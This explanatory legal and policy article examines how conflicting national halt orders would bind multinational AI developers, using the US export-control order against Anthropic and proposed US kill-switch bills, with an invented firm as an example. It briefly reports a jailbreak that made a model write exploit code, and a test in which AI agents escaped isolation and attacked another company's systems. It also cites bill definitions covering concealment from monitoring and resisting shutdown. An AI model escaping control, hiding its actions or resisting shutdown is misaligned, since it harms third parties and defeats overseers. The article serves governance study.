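# Multinational AI developers subject to conflicting national halt orders

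## What is a halt order, and what makes two of them conflict?

A halt order is a legally binding government instruction to stop training, running, releasing or giving access to an AI model. Governments already issue similar orders in other industries. An aviation regulator, for example, can ground a type of aircraft. Halt orders are harder to apply to AI developers because the largest of them work in several countries at once. A developer may have its parent company in one country, its researchers in a second and its computers in a third. Each of those governments has some claim to tell the developer to stop, and they may disagree about whether it should, what it should stop, or for how long.

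Location matters because a model can be copied and run elsewhere. A training run is a computation that uses a very large number of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, to produce the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which a run can resume. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A government that switches off a model in one building, unlike an inspector who seals a factory, may therefore achieve very little if there is a second copy abroad. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) makes the general point that many actors share control of an AI system that acts on its own, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

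### Orders, requests and off switches

A halt order must be binding. In November 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This was not a halt order, because Anthropic made the decision itself and could reverse it without breaking any law. OpenAI's delay of its GPT-5.6 model earlier in the year comes closer, because the US government asked for it and OpenAI complied under protest. But Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements, so the request was not binding, even if refusing it would have been unwise.

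A legal duty to build an off switch is not a halt order. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a stop button or something similar, but it leaves open who may order someone to press it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

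Halt powers written for AI are therefore scarce and exist mainly as proposals, so a government that wants to stop a model may have to use another body of law. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The most detailed proposal for a dedicated power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as a system escaping its operator's control or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

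### Five things an order can stop

A government that wants to "stop the AI" has to choose what to stop, and the choice decides what carries on.

A halt order can take five forms. It can stop a training run. Models already on sale keep working, and the developer keeps its checkpoints, so it can resume the run later, or elsewhere if nobody prevents it. It can stop internal use, in which the developer's own staff and software agents work with a model that has not been released to customers. Internal use is the hardest of the five to observe from outside. It can stop public release, whether the developer sells access over the internet or publishes the weights for anyone to download. An order that comes after the weights are published does not affect copies people have already downloaded. It can stop access by certain people, based on their nationality, location or account. Or it can close a data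 centre, which stops everything running there, including other tenants' work, but does not affect copies of the weights held elsewhere.

Lawmakers have not agreed on which activities to cover. The House bill covers inference (running a finished model to get answers), user access, individual accounts and shutting the technology down, but does not mention training runs. It applies only to companies that offer their technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a developer with no outside customers. Another House bill, the *Frontier Act*, uses broader terms, distinguishing between a model's development, storage, use and deployment in its definition of catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release, according to UA.News.

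These differences cause many of the apparent conflicts between governments. If one country halts a training run and another permits sales of last year's model, the two have not yet disagreed, because their decisions cover different activities.

### The company that receives the order

A multinational developer is usually a corporate group, a set of legally separate companies under common control. The parent company controls each subsidiary by owning shares in it. A subsidiary is a legal person with its own contracts, debts and directors. The directors run the subsidiary and owe it legal duties, and they answer to the law of the country where it is incorporated, whatever the parent would prefer. A branch is a company's office in another country and has no separate legal existence, so an order to the branch is an order to the company.

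The home state is the country where the parent company is incorporated and managed. A host state is any other country where the group has a subsidiary, staff or computers.

Calder is an invented AI developer that serves as an example here. The parent company, Calder Inc., is a Delaware corporation with its head office in the United States, and it owns the weights of the group's models. It has two subsidiaries: Calder Research Ltd in London, which employs most of the scientists, and Calder Ireland Ltd, which signs the contracts with European customers. The group owns no data centres but leases one in Texas and one in Norway, and it can use either or both for a training run. The United States is Calder's home state. The United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway are host states, Norway only because of the leased data centre.

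Separate legal personality affects who receives a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act would count the revenue of a company's affiliates to determine whether the company is large enough to regulate. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner. The order, however, would go to the company that operates the model and offers it to others, and the bill contains no separate command to the affiliates. If that company were Calder Inc., the scientists in London would have received no American order, only whatever instruction their parent company passed on.

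### Making rules and enforcing them

People often confuse the different powers called "jurisdiction". *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the three that American lawyers distinguish. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

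States have broad power to make rules. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1987, lists the usual grounds. A state may regulate conduct on its territory, the conduct of its nationals anywhere, conduct abroad that has or is meant to have a substantial effect at home, and certain conduct abroad that threatens its security. The United States could regulate Calder on the first two grounds, since Calder operates in Texas and its parent company is American. Britain has Calder's scientists, Norway its machines and Ireland its sales, so each could regulate what happens on its own territory. A country where Calder has no presence might still argue that a dangerous model would have substantial effects there.

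So states' authority to regulate normally overlaps, and the law does little to limit this. The 1987 text added that a state may not regulate where that would be unreasonable, given the links and interests of other states. As Ryngaert explains, the 2018 edition treats that limit as a principle for interpreting American statutes and no longer as a rule of international law.

Enforcement is far narrower. Ryngaert writes that a state may enforce its law only on its own territory, and that foreign officials ordinarily need the local government's consent to act there. American marshals cannot enter the Norwegian data centre and shut it down without Norway's consent. But the United States can act against people and assets within its own borders, by fining Calder Inc., seizing its bank accounts or prosecuting its executives, until the parent orders the Norwegian machines shut down. Norwegian police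 can enter the data centre, but they have no power in Texas.

Even the power to make rules may be limited in practice, because courts often read statutes as applying only within a country's borders. The Serious Fraud Office, a British prosecutor, can require people to produce documents, and refusal is a crime. In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that this power did not cover documents that an American company held outside the United Kingdom. The court's reason, which the law firm Arthur Cox quotes in *UK Supreme Court Curbs SFO's Ability to Get Overseas Documents*, was that KBR Inc "is not a UK company" and had never had a registered office or carried on business there. The ruling did not protect British companies, and another law firm, Morrison & Foerster, in *Serious Fraud Office Document Requests Not Effective Against Non-UK Companies*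 (2021), expected the prosecutor to keep compelling them to hand over documents from servers abroad.

A British halt power in similarly general words would probably bind Calder Research but not Calder Inc. The case concerned the meaning of one statute, though, and Parliament could write a halt power that expressly covered foreign parents. The problem would then be enforcing it against them.

### When two orders truly conflict

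A company may be able to obey two governments even when they want opposite things from it. The leading American authority on this point is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993). Several American states and private parties had accused a group of London reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) of conspiring to restrict the insurance coverage available in the United States, in breach of American antitrust law. The reinsurers, supported by the British government, replied that Parliament had set up its own regulatory regime for their market and that their conduct was consistent with it.

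The Court held that this was not a conflict. The majority asked whether someone subject to two states' rules "can comply with the laws of both". British law allowed the conduct but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed American law without breaking British law. A strong British policy of encouraging the conduct would not have changed the result. On this approach, a true conflict exists only when no course of action obeys both states' laws.

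The Justices split five to four, and critics thought the ruling too neat. Lowenfeld (1995), in *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe*, wrote that redefining the word "conflict" could not make the underlying issues go away. He was hardly neutral, since he had worked on the reinsurers' case and was closely associated with the disputed parts of the Restatement. But his complaint has force, because a government whose policy another state has just overridden will see a conflict whatever the courts call it. The narrow definition is still the more useful one for a company's lawyers, because it separates cases where obeying both states is impossible from those where it is only expensive or politically unwelcome.

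### Four situations for Calder

There is no true conflict when one state orders a halt and the other is silent. Suppose Britain orders Calder Research to stop work on a new model, and the United States has no rule on the matter. Calder can obey both states by stopping, because no American law requires it to build the model. This holds even if American officials have spent the year urging developers to go faster, because encouragement is not a command. Calder may lose a great deal of money, and Washington may be furious, but stopping breaks neither state's law. Calder may also be tempted to stop only in London and carry on in Texas. Whether it lawfully can depends on how widely Britain drew the order.

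**One state halts and the other orders continuation.** Suppose Norway orders the training run on its territory to stop, while the United States, which wants the model for defence work, orders Calder Inc. to finish it. Whether the orders truly conflict depends on what the American order requires. If it only requires a finished model by some date, Calder can move a checkpoint to Texas and complete the run there, provided that Norwegian law lets the checkpoint leave and Texas has the spare chips. If it requires the Norwegian machines to keep running, Calder cannot obey both states, and its lawyers must rely on comity (the restraint a court shows towards another state's laws) or on the defence that a foreign government compelled the conduct.

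**One state halts and the other forbids a step needed to comply.** Switching a model off is rarely illegal, but proving that it is off can be. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to preserve the weights and the telemetry (the system's operating records) and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review. If Norway passed a similar law entitling its inspectors to examine Calder's weights, American export rules might forbid Calder to show them. The position is uncertain even for governments on good terms with Washington. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists as unanswered whether the Trump administration's unpublished AI framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Calder could stop the model, which is the most important part of the order, and still be in breach of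 the rest. An American licence to show the weights would resolve the conflict, but only if it came before the Norwegian deadline.

**Both states halt, but on different terms.** Usually Calder can satisfy both orders by following the stricter one. If one government bars foreign users and the other bars all users, Calder bars all users. If one order lasts a month and the other three months, Calder waits three months. Differences in length are likely because the proposals specify little about when an order ends. California officials have suggested a state power under which a shutdown order would lapse once the imminent danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The federal kill-switch bill has no provision on when an order ends.

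Following the stricter order does not work when the two orders require opposite things. Suppose the United States orders Calder to preserve the weights as evidence and Norway orders it to delete them as a hazard. If Norway's order covers only the copy in the Norwegian data centre, Calder can comply with both orders by deleting that copy and keeping the one in Texas. If it covers every copy in the group's possession, Calder cannot comply with both.

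## What happened when the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users?

The one well-documented halt order against a frontier AI developer came from the developer's own government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to San Francisco-based Anthropic to say it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, including Americans, and general access returned nineteen days later. The case shows that one government can remove a product worldwide by ordering a single company to restrict it. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between governments, because no other government appears to have given Anthropic an order.

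### The shutdown and the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defending computer networks.

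Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, for Fable 5. With it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and acted on it, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

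Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. He wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement had no end date. Lutnick cited laws covering civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why these models needed restricting, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

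The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers. Its other models stayed on sale. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, said the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose (Reddie, 2026, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Perhaps it did, but Anthropic faced criminal penalties and had good reason not to guess which users were foreign.

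Talks began quickly, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting Commerce officials on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later negotiated with Lutnick. According to people interviewed for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept out of the way, which helped to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies without a licence. He also cleared foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use the model.

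This brought back the version with fewer safeguards while the public version stayed off, probably because Commerce could vet a list of named organisations but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. It also trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would wrongly block more ordinary coding work. For future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic said it would give government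 evaluators early access and lend them technical staff.

S&P Global (2026) later described the restriction as only partially reversed, whereas Anthropic says Commerce lifted it. The difference may be due to Mythos 5, since on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners, American and foreign, could have it.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented export controls as a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out this account beside Anthropic's.

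Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. As Under Secretary of Commerce, he heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the order rested on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department, for the technical assessment.

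Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model that Anthropic tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

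These test results come from a company defending its product, but they are specific enough for others to check. In the exchanges that S&P Global reported, Kessler offered no findings to counter them.

How much Anthropic's comparisons matter depends on what would justify a control. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, separates two approaches in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). A government might restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, which would make the comparisons close to decisive. Or it might restrict any model that has a dangerous capability, whatever else is on the market, which would make them irrelevant. Hoefer thinks the second approach deserves more respect than its critics give it, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and proof that a model's capability is new may come too late.

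But nearly every frontier model has some capability of this sort, so a government that took the second approach would have to restrict Anthropic's competitors too. Rozenshtein noted that the administration reportedly had no plans to do so and that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, had publicly celebrated the order. The Pentagon had been feuding with Anthropic for months over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. Washington's later request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 makes the treatment of Anthropic look somewhat less selective.

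A ban on foreign users is also a strange remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. It would make more sense if officials were worried about who already had the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials had expressed concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer cautions that a related account, that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos, came from a single source, and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. The simpler explanation may be that officials used export law because it was available, and export law governs foreign access.

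### From statute to letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily the bureau puts a product on a control list, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have listed model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. So Lutnick needed a way to control something that was not on the list.

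He used an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter binds the company immediately, and the bureau does not have to consult the public first. Kessler told the committee that such letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this letter as unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

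Lutnick cited two legal provisions, neither of which clearly supports the order. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and it is hard to see how that justifies a ban on Canadians. The other, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what facts showed a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

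For people inside the United States, the order relied on the deemed-export rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

Companies incorporated abroad count as foreign persons. If Lutnick had sent the same letter to Calder Inc., the invented American parent, the company would have needed a licence to share the model with Calder Research Ltd, its subsidiary in London.

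### Is using a model an export?

When someone types a question into Fable 5, a server receives it and sends back an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has exported anything, which is the main legal question in the case.

Rozenshtein considers three things Commerce might have meant to control. Model weights are the clearest candidate, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

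The model's answers might also be controlled. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify.

Rozenshtein doubts the broadest possibility, that all remote use counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to some remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Rozenshtein concludes that the government had a plausible legal framework, but that a ban on all foreign use would also need the justification that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

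Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the letter's text made the government's position harder to defend. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention any category of answers, so the theory about answers does not match his order.

The remaining claim is that letting someone use the model counts as a "release" of it, which the deemed-export rule requires. In 2016 the bureau explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology and that potential access is not enough. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The essay concludes that if using the model is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

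Commerce's best argument is probably distillation. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, so some of the capability leaves the country even though the weights do not. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, which is converted into object code that a computer can run. A skilled person can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

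The analogy is a good reading of the current regulations, but it doesn't address the security problem, because a foreign laboratory can still copy a model's abilities by asking it questions. Congress could close that gap by amending the statute, which would be a sounder basis for restricting access than a letter.

A court briefly had a chance to decide the matter. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Because these developers were outside the United States, their case raised the simpler question of whether answering a prompt from another country is an export, and did not depend on the deemed-export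 rule.

Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over how the Pentagon had treated it, but it stayed out of this case and thanked officials for working to resolve the matter. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, leaving open whether the directive was lawful. Commerce can still send another letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

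### How allies reacted, and who lost access

The European Commission objected within two days, but neither its statements nor those of European politicians required Anthropic to do anything. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode further illustrated why Europe needed technological sovereignty, the Reuters journalists Foo and Bayer reported. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that Europe was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk" (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). Politicians who agree on little else, among them Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined the calls for AI sovereignty, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

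Apart from customers, the people most clearly hurt by the order were Anthropic's foreign employees. From 12 to 26 June the company needed a licence to let them use either model, wherever they worked. Neither of Anthropic's two public statements describes how it applied this rule inside the company.

The ban was broad enough to cover Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but it is unclear whether the institute was still using either model on 12 June. It had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, was using either model then. Regnier spoke of the consequences for European users but not of the Commission's own access.

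British officials had another reason to worry on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Its director told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

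In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, though he did not list them all. He added that anyone who relies on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### What the order did not stop

The order barred certain people from using the product, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing it. The order also interrupted internal use, but only by foreign staff. The licence requirement did not forbid training, so Anthropic could have begun a new training run on 13 June, and it did train a new classifier while the ban was in force.

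The same legal tool could still disrupt training, at least for a developer that works in several countries. If Calder Inc. sent a checkpoint from Texas to Norway, it would be exporting the weights themselves, and nobody in the debate over Fable 5 doubts that weights are the clearest case for export control. A letter requiring a licence for that transfer could stop the Norwegian half of a training run, even if it didn't mention training.

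Anthropic did not face a true conflict of laws. The European Commission complained, but European law did not require the company to keep Fable 5 running, so it could obey the US order without breaking European law. The British case in September was similar, because developers give models to the AI Security Institute under voluntary agreements. If an Act of Parliament had required Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the institute in June, the company could not have complied with both the Act and Lutnick's letter.

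## Which governments can order a halt, and how far does each order reach?

As of December 2026, the powers written specifically to stop AI training are still proposals. The United States can already use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, or emergency economic powers. Britain has emergency regulations meant for disasters. China and the European Union have AI laws, but these mainly govern what developers offer to the public there and don't stop a training run in Texas. The American proposals would reach furthest, and one would bind a developer's foreign subsidiaries as well as the parent company.

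Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding stopping requirements. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what a company must preserve, or when it may switch the system back on. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a system had spread bad information or hurt the economy or society, the gap was usually in the law or in institutions. When the harm was physical, or an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) was involved, people more often lacked the technical means to stop it. These results are rough because they depend on the models' judgement of what somebody could have done, but they suggest that new legal powers alone won't be enough to stop an agent.

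### What Washington can already use

Congress has not passed a law for halting AI systems. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI a week before the Anthropic directive, but it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, as Perez points out.

Apart from export controls, the US government's strongest power probably comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The President can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

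The Act suits some AI dangers better than others. If a hostile state were using a model made by Calder, the invented developer, the President could forbid Calder Inc. to deal with that state. He would have a harder time using the Act if officials feared the model might escape its operators in Texas, because that threat does not come from abroad. The Act also has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Any developer whose model produces text would surely make the same argument, but it is unclear whether the argument would succeed.

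US sanctions normally bind American citizens wherever they are, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Most programmes do not directly bind foreign subsidiaries, although the Iran programme does. An emergency order would therefore bind Calder Inc. and any Americans working in the London office, but usually not Calder Research.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. To be covered, a company must meet a revenue test, and the computing power used to develop its system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At the maximum daily fine, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules, such as the requirement to maintain the ability to shut its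 system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Besides deaths, covered incidents include unintended behaviour that causes at least $100 million of economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing its capabilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control. An alarming test result would not qualify, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

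That exclusion could matter a lot. In July, during an internal test of cyber skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Perez. OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so an attack on another company's computers is probably no longer part of a test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a government that needed to act quickly would not want to litigate the point.

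The bill has no nationality requirement, so a foreign developer that sold access to Americans could fall within it. Homeland Security could also investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law". But American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so a foreign company would have a good argument against an American order to stop serving customers in its own country.

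The bill was introduced on 23 July, according to the House record. It has support in both parties, but PolicyRisk (2026), a site that tracks legislation, listed no roll-call votes on it after its latest cosponsors joined in October.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, contains the most detailed of the proposed halt powers. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The emergency power has no revenue threshold, so it could cover a developer that uses its best model only internally. The kill-switch bill would not cover such a developer.

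The Commerce Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". In outline, this is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, engaging in certain harmful conduct (such as a cyberattack) without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Unlike Homeland Security under the kill-switch bill, Commerce could act before anything went wrong.

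An order would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the danger, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Normally the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. The provisional order would last up to 45 days. During that time the developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but no court could suspend the order except on a constitutional claim. A final order would then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time.

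So a Calder training run might stand idle for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the danger was real. But the order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once Calder met them. That is more than the other American proposals offer, and it would help a company trying to reconcile the order with one from another government.

The bill would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and helped the developer break it. That last group could include the owner of Calder's leased data centre in Norway, but it is unclear how much an American court could do to a Norwegian landlord with no American assets.

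Each part of the bill's definition of an affiliate refers to control "through an intermediary", whereas laws of this kind usually cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the definition may leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, such as Calder Research. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it might make little difference, because Calder Research would still be bound if it knew of the order and carried on the forbidden work with its parent. But a halt order meant to cover a whole corporate group shouldn't depend on those conditions.

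An order would also cover fine-tuned copies of the restricted model (copies given further training) and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This only partly addresses distillation, because the order would not bind a foreign laboratory that copied the model without Calder's cooperation.

**Penalties.** Each violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The risk of prison may worry individuals more than the fine worries the company. A director of Calder Research who kept a project going because British law required it might have to avoid travelling to the United States.

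**Other federal powers.** The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The aim is presumably to prevent another improvised order like the one in June. But the limit applies only when the government acts on that ground. Lutnick cited military-intelligence risks in June, and a future Commerce Secretary could do the same and argue that the order was unrelated to catastrophic risk. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but only after someone sued.

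The bill is not law. It was introduced on 23 July and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both House bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In September, Semafor described a Senate bill from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not yet public.

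### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic has responded to the June shutdown by circulating its own draft bill. After the shutdown, the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted by Perez.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order a suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The threshold, almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, is an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its creator's control. No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development,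 deployment or internal use.

Requiring a judge's order first would have changed what happened on 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter in the evening and had no hearing. It would also slow the government in an emergency, although American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The company has an interest in making itself hard to stop. The high threshold would have blocked the June order unless officials could show that the jailbreak behind it threatened harm on that scale. However, foreign courts and companies may take a judge's reasoned ruling on evidence more seriously than a politician's letter.

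### California

Even a US state's halt order could have worldwide effects, because many of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In November 2026 he released recommendations that go further than the bill.

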